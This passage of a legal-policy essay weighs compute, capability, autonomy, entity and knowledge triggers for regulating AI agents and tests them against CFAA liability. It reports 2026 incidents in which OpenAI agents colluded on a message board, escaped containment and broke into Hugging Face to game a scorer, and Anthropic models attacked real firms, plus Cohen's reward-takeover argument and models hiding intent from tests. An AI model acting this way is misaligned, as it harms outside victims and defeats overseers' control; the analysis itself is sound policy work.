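Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about two operations to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work backwards through the model and calculate how to adjust each parameter.

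Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) rounds the training text to 15 trillion tokens and gets much the same result. The model is well above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. It is below the 10²⁶ threshold in several American bills and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. To reach 10²⁶ with the same text, Meta would have needed a model of about 1.07 trillion parameters.

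The main advantage of a trigger based on training compute is that a developer knows months ahead whether the law will apply, because it chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Nobody has to test the model or guess what its users will want. However, compute is only a proxy for danger, and Osogami calls the usual thresholds arbitrary. He also objects that they ignore *inference*, the computation a model performs when answering a question or working on a task, which now provides much of an agent's reasoning ability.

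### Counting dollars

Development cost is a similar proxy that legislators find easier to explain. SB 1047 set a $100 million minimum alongside its compute threshold, mainly to reassure small companies. But the two measures diverge as the price of compute changes. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so a law with a $100 million threshold covers it. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million and the law no longer covers it, even though the resulting model is just as capable.

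A compute threshold has the opposite problem. As chips get cheaper, a training run above the threshold stays covered, but more companies can afford one, including some of the smaller firms that Howard worries about. A legislature that requires a model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds protects the small firms, but accepts that the law will gradually stop covering some powerful models as chips get cheaper.

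### A threshold in operation

A direct trigger depends on tests of what the model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open an unprecedented route to harm. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing such a model, even if it doesn't plan to release it, and must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

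For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws that are unknown to a program's makers, and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected critical systems and at every level of severity, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end when somebody gives it only a general goal.

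Both conditions require autonomy as well as skill, so a model that could find the same flaws only with an expert guiding each step would not meet either.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That doubt was enough to start some of the duties. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and gave both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. The company estimated that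 monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI didn't rely on that score, because Astra's training data might have included descriptions of those flaws. It made a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

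OpenAI then prepared to release Astra. It planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and trained it to refuse more of the requests attackers might make. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is the best evidence so far that a capability-based trigger can work in practice. Precautions began before Astra had harmed anyone, and nobody had to prove what a user or a manager intended. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided its own safeguards were good enough. It also delayed the larger training runs but continued smaller ones under stricter controls. This complied with the rule to "halt further development" only if the new controls already met a Critical standard, and no outside body had the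 power to decide whether they did.

OpenAI can also change its own rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided overall risk did not rise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. The revision may be justified, since much of the text dated from 2023. But a threshold is hard to rely on if the company can revise it once its models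 get there, which is a strong argument for putting the threshold in a statute.

### Agents that plan too far ahead

The strictest proposal based on autonomy would stop some systems from being built at all. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2024, made this proposal about what it calls long-term planning agents. The term covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, discussed this definition in an interview with the Center for AI Policy.

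The main example is an agent trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which developers score the system's behaviour and adjust it to earn higher scores, or rewards, over a long period. A system that only imitates people would fall outside the definition, because its actions advance a goal about as well as a person's would. One of Cohen's own designs might also fall outside it. That agent works in a sealed room and pursues only rewards it receives before the door opens, so it could be very intelligent and still have no incentive to affect the world outside. The proposed trigger therefore depends on how far ahead an agent plans as well as on its ability.

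Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers from building such agents if the agents are "sufficiently capable", and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting, so that a government can find out about an unlawful project before it is finished. Regulators would use proxies to judge capability. As Osogami points out, training compute is the only specific proxy that Cohen and colleagues suggest, so at this point the autonomy trigger depends on the formula above.

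Their fear rests on an argument about incentives. An agent that maximises its reward learns where the reward comes from, and the people who supply it might one day withhold it or switch the agent off. If the agent can take control of the supply and keep everyone else away from it, it gets more reward than it would by doing what it was told. In the interview, Cohen lists the conditions for this to happen. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do, act rationally when it is uncertain, and be open to the possibility that tampering with its reward would bring more of it. It must also lose little by experimenting, and a successful takeover must be possible.

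The assumption about tampering is the most doubtful. Training by reward favours behaviour that has earned reward in the past, but the finished system won't necessarily pursue reward for its own sake. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he argues that nobody knows how to build those reliably. He would relax the ban once somebody does.

Cohen and colleagues hold that a regulator cannot settle this doubt by testing, the usual method for a drug or a brake. To see whether an agent would escape human control, an evaluator must give it either a real opportunity, which might end in an escape, or a fake one, which a capable agent might recognise. An agent that recognises the test has every reason to behave well until the test ends. Cohen adds in the interview that years of successful tests on weaker agents would then reveal nothing about the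 first agent able to recognise them.

One of OpenAI's tests of Astra illustrates the difficulty. The company gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether they would attack those instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's training may have made Astra more obedient, but on Cohen's argument, a model that had noticed the trap would have produced the same result. The test still had some value, since it caught GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions in use. But the same limit applies to most safety tests. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, concluded in December 2024 that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do. This makes it easier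 to show that a system is dangerous than that it is safe.

It is unclear whether today's models fall under the ban. In the 2024 interview, Cohen classed chatbots as weak reinforcement learners because most of their strength came from imitating human text. According to Goemans and colleagues, training after that imitation stage has since become steadily more important and more expensive. If developers now use more of it to reward success on long tasks, their models will come closer to the definition of a long-term planning agent, even if nobody set out to build one.

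### Autonomy as a legal test

A milder law could leave such agents legal and impose duties that grow with their autonomy. Engineers already grade self-driving cars in this way, on a scale from 0 to 5 that depends largely on how much of the driving, and of watching the road, remains the driver's job. For software agents, a legislature could use the amount of human approval. The importer's agent might work at any of these levels:

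| Level of autonomy | The supplier's login |
|---|---|
| The agent suggests actions and a person carries them out | A clerk reaches the login page and stops |
| The agent acts, but a person approves each action | The clerk sees a request to use a password and can refuse |
| A person approves a plan and the agent carries it out | The clerk approves "collect delivery times", which doesn't mention the login |
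| A person sets the goal and sees only the result | The clerk receives the finished table |

The important change is between the second and third rows, because from the third row on the agent can break in without anyone noticing. A statute might require a log of the agent's actions from the third row and a tested way to stop it from the fourth. It would also have to specify whether the trigger depends on the level at which the agent is being run or the levels at which it can run. Many agents can work at all four levels, and a user may be able to change the level with a setting. A test based on the setting is narrower, but the developer cannot know before release which setting customers will choose.

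Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating an agent by how many actions it may take in a row without human involvement. He starts with a single action, which he considers harmless in normal conditions because developers can identify and exclude harmful actions. If experience shows that every sequence of up to, say, 99 actions carries very low risk, a regulator can allow 100 and then review the evidence again. Sequences of thousands or millions of actions would stay forbidden until there were grounds for confidence in them. An agent can count its own actions, so the regulator wouldn't need to observe everything the agent affects.

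The count is easy to check but measures danger poorly. The importer's agent needed only a few actions to find the password, log in and copy the figures, while a harmless agent might take thousands to sort a photo archive. The count also depends heavily on how an action is defined, and a single command can delete a database. A human check between sequences would not help much if a tired clerk approved whatever the agent proposed.

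OpenAI's framework avoids some of these problems by considering autonomy and dangerous skills together. It defines "long-range autonomy" as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack. In the 2025 version, this ability creates a fixed duty only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked area such as cybersecurity. The company must then produce a report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own. An agent that could work unsupervised for a month would need no such report if all it could do was sort photographs.

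## Proposals that combine the two triggers

OpenAI's autonomy rule takes effect only when the same model meets two conditions. Several other proposals combine different kinds of facts, such as what a system can do, what its developer knew about it, the purpose it is sold for and how much the company spends. Their supporters have their own reasons and aren't simply seeking a compromise between Perault and Bengio.

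### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should apply to a company based on the company's own characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

Their main evidence against using models as the trigger is o1, which OpenAI released in the autumn of 2024, around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, so it did better with more time and computing power for each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

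Counting training compute is also harder than the formula in the last section suggests. Developers now use models to write training text for other models, and a legislature would have to decide whether the computation behind that text counts. It would face the same question about failed training runs that engineers restart from a saved copy, and about models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers can answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, so identically worded laws could cover a model in one state but not in the other.

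A legislature could avoid counting by using measured danger as the trigger, as OpenAI's framework does. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would then have a reason not to look for danger in their models, because they would come under regulation only if they found it. For now, the public depends on these companies to look.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's security. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even though each falls below the threshold. The number of agents mattered in the Hugging Face attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had exchanged messages and files to coordinate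 it.

Rules on uses have different faults, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little to detect it, and it makes no sense to ask them to manage the risk that the model will blackmail them. Rules on uses can also reach absurdly far. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

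Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. This threshold gives very different results from SB 1047's minimum of $100 million per model. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion on forty training runs of $30 million each has no model above SB 1047's minimum, but the sample statute applies to the whole laboratory. A start-up that spends $150 million on one model exceeds SB 1047's minimum but is far below the sample statute's $1 billion.

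Once the law applies to a company, nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. The company might have to report regularly whether it has found dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or running. These reports would be useful for agents that never reach a customer. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI says that the Hugging Face attack was carried out mainly by a research model it used only internally.

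The drawback is that the sample statute doesn't control dangerous models from cheaper sources. It wouldn't apply to a firm with a budget of $80 million that trained a model that can break into hospital networks, or that retrained an open-weight model to stop refusing requests to do so. If a company above the threshold published the original weights, the statute could regulate its decision to publish, but not what others later did with the copies.

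Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. The early warning from monitoring large laboratories is worth much less if cheaper models gain the same abilities within a few weeks, or if a small firm develops them first.

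A legislature can also base a trigger on characteristics of both companies and their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations and then regulating all its risky activities. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has proposed a framework that adds financial tests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only developers that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

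Anthropic's draft bill would require companies to test and report if their business and training were large enough, and it has a second trigger for blocking a model, based on the danger of that model. The government could block a model only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or gravely injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge. Anthropic would have to obey these rules itself, but it would also benefit because the bill would override some state laws.

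### What the developer knew

Unlike these company rules, the AI Agent Accountability Act depends on someone's state of mind. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill on 1 October 2026. Their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a way to hold operators and developers liable for hacking incidents. The bill is separate from the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

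MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes two tests for liability. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal and civil liability.

"Knowingly" is easy to prove against an operator if it applies only to running the agent, since the furniture importer knew it was running one. "Recklessly" is harder, because in this wording it describes the agent, while the Model Penal Code's test concerns a person's awareness of risk. Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, applies the word to people, saying users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

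On Hawley's account, the importer wouldn't be liable for the first break-in, because nobody there had noticed a risk. If the court instead judges the agent's conduct as it would judge a person's, the importer could be liable for the first break-in simply because it ran the agent. That would come close to vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. The supplier would also have to show damage or loss. Copying the figures might not count, but the cost of investigating the break-in probably would.

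The developer's test combines the two kinds of trigger more closely. It applies when an agent has a dangerous capability that the developer knew about or should have known about, even if the developer did not expect a break-in. A company that has measured its agent's hacking skills and published the score would find it hard to deny that it knew about them.

"Reason to know" is an objective standard, so it could also apply to a start-up that never ran a test but built its purchasing agent on a model whose maker had published such a score. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a narrower rule that would let prosecutors charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. A company could escape that rule by not testing, which is the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. The "reason to know" wording removes most of the advantage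 of not testing.

A "reason to know" standard also brings criminal law close to punishing negligence. Murphy says that executives who don't develop AI responsibly should "face prison time". Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. A legislature could address this objection by accepting "reason to know" in civil suits but requiring actual knowledge for a prison sentence.

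Suppose the importer's agent breaks into one supplier's system in March, and the supplier complains to both the importer and the developer. In June the agent breaks into another supplier's system. On Hawley's account of recklessness, the tests would give these results:

| What a court must find | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| The importer knowingly ran an agent | Yes | Yes |
| The importer was reckless | No, because nobody there had noticed the risk | Probably, if it changed nothing after the complaint |
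| The developer knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Yes, if it had tested the agent or should have | Yes |
| The developer lacked reasonable safeguards | Open to dispute, since a court must decide what a careful developer would have done | Easier to prove, unless the developer had fixed the fault |

So the developer could be liable in March, three months before the importer. If another customer's agent breaks in for the first time in June, they have the same defence the importer had in March, unless the developer has warned the customer.

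The Hugging Face attack is a good test of the bill, though the Constitution bars Congress from criminalizing it retroactively. OpenAI was both developer and operator. It knew its models could hack, since it was measuring their hacking ability, so a case against it as developer would depend on its safeguards.

It is less clear whether this was a first incident or a second. In May, two months earlier, someone used hundreds of packages to attack RubyGems, a software package registry. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later traced that attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents. OpenAI has said it is investigating. The earlier attack would do little to prove recklessness unless someone at OpenAI knew of the connection before July, in which case a prosecutor could argue that the company ran its agents despite a known risk.

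An operator that monitors its agents poorly may therefore stay ignorant and avoid the charge. Careful supervision is also difficult. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents act so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A developer would benefit less from poor monitoring, because a court might treat it as a missing safeguard.

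RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the people who commit a crime should answer for it, and compares the bill to holding carmakers responsible when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison doesn't fit the importer's case, which involved no criminal. It is stronger when a criminal deliberately directs an agent to hack, because the developer's test, as MeriTalk describes it, makes no exception for such misuse. RedState also doubts that the bill will advance in this Congress. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

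Knowledge can also trigger a much lighter duty. A June text of the AI Incident Reporting Act from the Office of Rep. Moran (2026) gives developers seven days to report certain behaviour by a covered model, such as attempts to evade human oversight or deceive evaluators. The seven days begin when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that the behaviour has occurred. This seems to require actual belief, so a developer who should have noticed the behaviour but didn't would have no duty to report it. Adding "reason to know" would extend the duty to that developer.

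### Purpose and compute in the EU's AI Act

The Hawley–Murphy bill requires both capability and knowledge before a developer is liable. The EU's AI Act has one trigger for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them, and either can create duties on its own.

For most high-risk systems, the trigger is the *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software sold for screening job applicants is generally high-risk, while similar software sold for sorting holiday photographs isn't. This resembles an intent-based trigger, but a regulator can mostly apply it by reading documents, without having to prove what anyone at the company was thinking.

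For general-purpose models, the trigger is "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk above the 10²⁵ operations mentioned earlier, although the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, using criteria that include the model's number of parameters, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

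A general agent fits neither regime well. Collecting delivery times isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the importer's agent doesn't create high-risk duties. If its underlying model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the model's provider must address systemic risks, which may include the risk of autonomous break-ins. If the model was trained with fewer, those duties apply only if the Commission designates it. The criteria on autonomy and tools are the Act's closest equivalent to an autonomy trigger, but they apply to the model, and the danger may come from the agent's other components.

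Suppose the importer then uses the same agent to rank job applicants. That use is on the list, and the importer may itself take on a provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose, even though the agent has become no better at breaking into computers.

Faroldi thinks the rules for general-purpose models don't solve the problem. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models lists the ability to act autonomously, evade oversight and plan far ahead among the sources of systemic risk, along with "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties. But its remedies, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse requests, suit a system that answers a prompt and stops. An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look innocent, so a filter that checked the importer's agent one action at a time might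 let it search a repository, enter a password and copy a table.

An agent's actions, such as sending an email or altering a file, can also change the risks that somebody has already assessed. Faroldi concludes that no provider can list the possible harms of a sufficiently general agent in advance. That is probably true of a complete list, but a provider doesn't need one to foresee that an agent with web access might use a password nobody gave it, especially after the incidents of 2026.

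Faroldi proposes measuring how likely agents in closed settings are to break specified rules. One version adds up the probability of each violation. Suppose evaluators give a coding agent 1,000 tasks in an isolated environment, and it uses a forbidden password in 4 of them and changes files outside its folder in 10. If both violations count equally, its risk is 0.004 + 0.010, or 0.014 violations per task. A regulator could set a maximum risk and give more weight to using the password, because stolen access does more damage.

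The estimate holds only while the agent stays in a setting like the one in the test, so a general agent would need a different approach. Faroldi proposes addressing legal duties directly to such an agent, as the law does with people, and having developers build agents that treat laws as reasons for action. He calls this technically demanding. Under his proposal, regulators could restrict agents to settings narrow enough to assess until developers can do this, which would in effect give each agent a fixed purpose again.

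### What remains in dispute

The supporters of all these proposals, and of a single trigger, still disagree on six points:

- When an agent breaks the law and no person meant it to, some think negligence and product liability are enough, while others want new offences or duties.
- Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system's own goals can count as intent, which a court might have to decide if "recklessly" describes the agent.
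- Supporters and critics of capability-based triggers differ over how many harmless systems these would cover and how many dangerous ones they would miss.
- Each side claims that the other's trigger is easier to evade, whether by dividing a task among several agents or by keeping a model just below a threshold.
- Developers, deployers and users can each give reasons why somebody else should carry the duty.
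- A prosecutor may be unable to prove intent and a regulator may be unable to measure capability, so it is uncertain which trigger a government could enforce.

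## When an agent breaks the law and no person meant it to

The importer's agent is invented, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each described how agents under test had attacked outside computers or people without being told to. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. These accounts show how well American hacking law, which relies heavily on intent, works when no person chose the crime.

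### What OpenAI's agents were asked to do

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given flaw in a program to build a working attack. Each agent had its own practice target and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had got in. People told the agents to hack, but only the practice target and only through the flaw named in the task. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, analysed about 1,300 transcripts and found that the instructions were clear about these limits. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet.

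Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that made no progress often looked for a way to cheat. They found an internal service where they could leave each other messages, and over about five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

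From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited weaknesses in the company's own systems and used login details that people had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the server workers that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

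OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

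The agents' written reasoning also shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the whole group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined quickly.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered this. The closest thing to an order came from other agents, which assigned tasks on the message board. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, and it admits in its report that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for getting round its limits. This behaviour became more common over one of the training runs. A court could regard that training as careless, but rewarding a habit by mistake is very different from intending a break-in.

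METR's findings are better evidence about the agents than about the company. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to assess whether the safeguards were adequate, which is what a court would most want to know. There was also so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they warn that its readings may have been too charitable.

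### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models to break into a machine and find a flag, and had said they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment.

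The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name happened to match the fictional target's. In all four runs its reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
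- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded later that the company was real, and stopped.

If the agents had been people, these cases would differ sharply from the one at Hugging Face. A security tester whose employer had assured him that every machine he could reach was a dummy would have a good defence to a hacking charge, at least until he noticed that one was real. OpenAI's agents had received no such assurance about Hugging Face. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to train its models properly. That description serves the company's interests, but it looks fair for two of the three incidents. It fits the Opus 4.7 incident less well, because the model carried on after identifying its target as real.

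### The CFAA, offence by offence

Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) contains several offences with different mental states. A law firm's note on Mondaq (2026) lists the main ones, which apply to a developer like OpenAI roughly as follows:

| Offence | Mental state | Applied to the developer |
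|---|---|---|
| Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent to enter | The agents obtained information, but no employee intended them to enter |
| Entering a computer to commit fraud | Intent to defraud | Nobody at the company was trying to defraud Hugging Face |
| Sending harmful code | Knowledge of sending it, and intent to cause damage | Staff knowingly started the agents, but did not know of the code or intend damage |
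| Causing damage after entering a computer | Intent to enter, then recklessness about damage | The test may have been reckless, but still no employee intended the entry |

The law firm sees most promise in the last offence. It suggests that a prosecutor could call it reckless to set a very capable model to exploit software flaws with its safeguards off and some link to the outside world. That may be a fair description of the test, but recklessness in this offence concerns the damage someone causes after intentionally entering a computer. The offence covers a hacker who breaks in to look around and carelessly crashes the server, but not a company that was careless about whether a break-in would happen. The CFAA also has a neighbouring offence that requires no mental state about the damage, but it still requires intentional entry.

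According to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, during the break-in, the facts that made it unauthorised. On 20 July, a week after its agents had lost access to Hugging Face, OpenAI connected them with the attack. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, and the earliest dated from April. Unless investigators find that somebody knew sooner, no employee at either company had the required knowledge during the break-ins.

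### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

People at OpenAI did know that their agents were getting out of bounds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's report gives the dates:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time.
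- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service they used for messages. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about.
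- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. That may not be a complete defence. A company knows things only through its staff, and some American courts add together what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court did in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. But OpenAI's report shows only that on 7 July its staff knew, between them, that agents could defeat the company's own containment. It doesn't show that anyone had yet noticed agents breaking into another company.

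This evidence supports recklessness better than knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that staff who found agents in control of an internal system and restarted the tests two days later had consciously ignored an obvious risk. OpenAI would reply that it had spent those two days fixing the weaknesses it had found, and that the agents then used a flaw nobody knew about. A jury might accept either account, but under the CFAA it would probably never have to choose, because the prosecution would already have failed to prove intent to enter. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make such evidence much more important.

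### The Morris worm

Commentators often cite as a precedent the case of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in November 1988 released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA as it then stood. The court held that the prosecution had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to damage them.

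Like an agent, the worm kept running without its author and did things he hadn't wanted. But Morris had designed it to enter computers on which he had no account, and only the amount of damage was an accident. OpenAI's staff had intended the agents to stay inside the test environment, so for them the entry itself was an accident. *Morris* would be a strong precedent against someone who sends an agent into one competitor's server and later learns that it has wrecked fifty others.

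The Mondaq note also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim to proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a customer's car. There too, the company had meant to access the computer. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity treated a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses a computer. On that reading, a prosecutor can't rely on the agents' apparent intent alone.

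### The argument over prosecution

Several experienced lawyers think a criminal case would fail. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, another former department official, told the Associated Press that any intent an agent may have would be hard to attribute to the company.

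Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as going ahead despite being "substantially certain the crime would occur". That is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge. OpenAI comes closer to meeting the Code's lower standard for recklessness, but the CFAA's requirement of intentional entry would still protect it.

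Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argued the opposite to a Senate hearing at the end of September. He said that any of the long reports on the incident would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Ohm is probably right about the result of replacing the word "agent" with "employee". A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, because the law treats an employee's intent as the company's own. But the substitution adds a human mind, which the prosecution lacks when the actor is an AI agent. Ohm has therefore shown that the law treats very similar events differently depending on who carried them out. That is a good reason for Congress to consider changing the law, but it doesn't help a prosecutor now. The substitution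 also works less well for Anthropic, because its agents would become employees misled by their own employer.

Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are meant to be neutral between technologies. Congress could keep the law neutral, though, by making it an offence to recklessly cause unauthorised access by any means. This would apply equally to a company that tests agents and a student who releases a worm. It might also cover a security researcher whose experiment escapes, so Congress would need to decide how serious the carelessness or the damage had to be.

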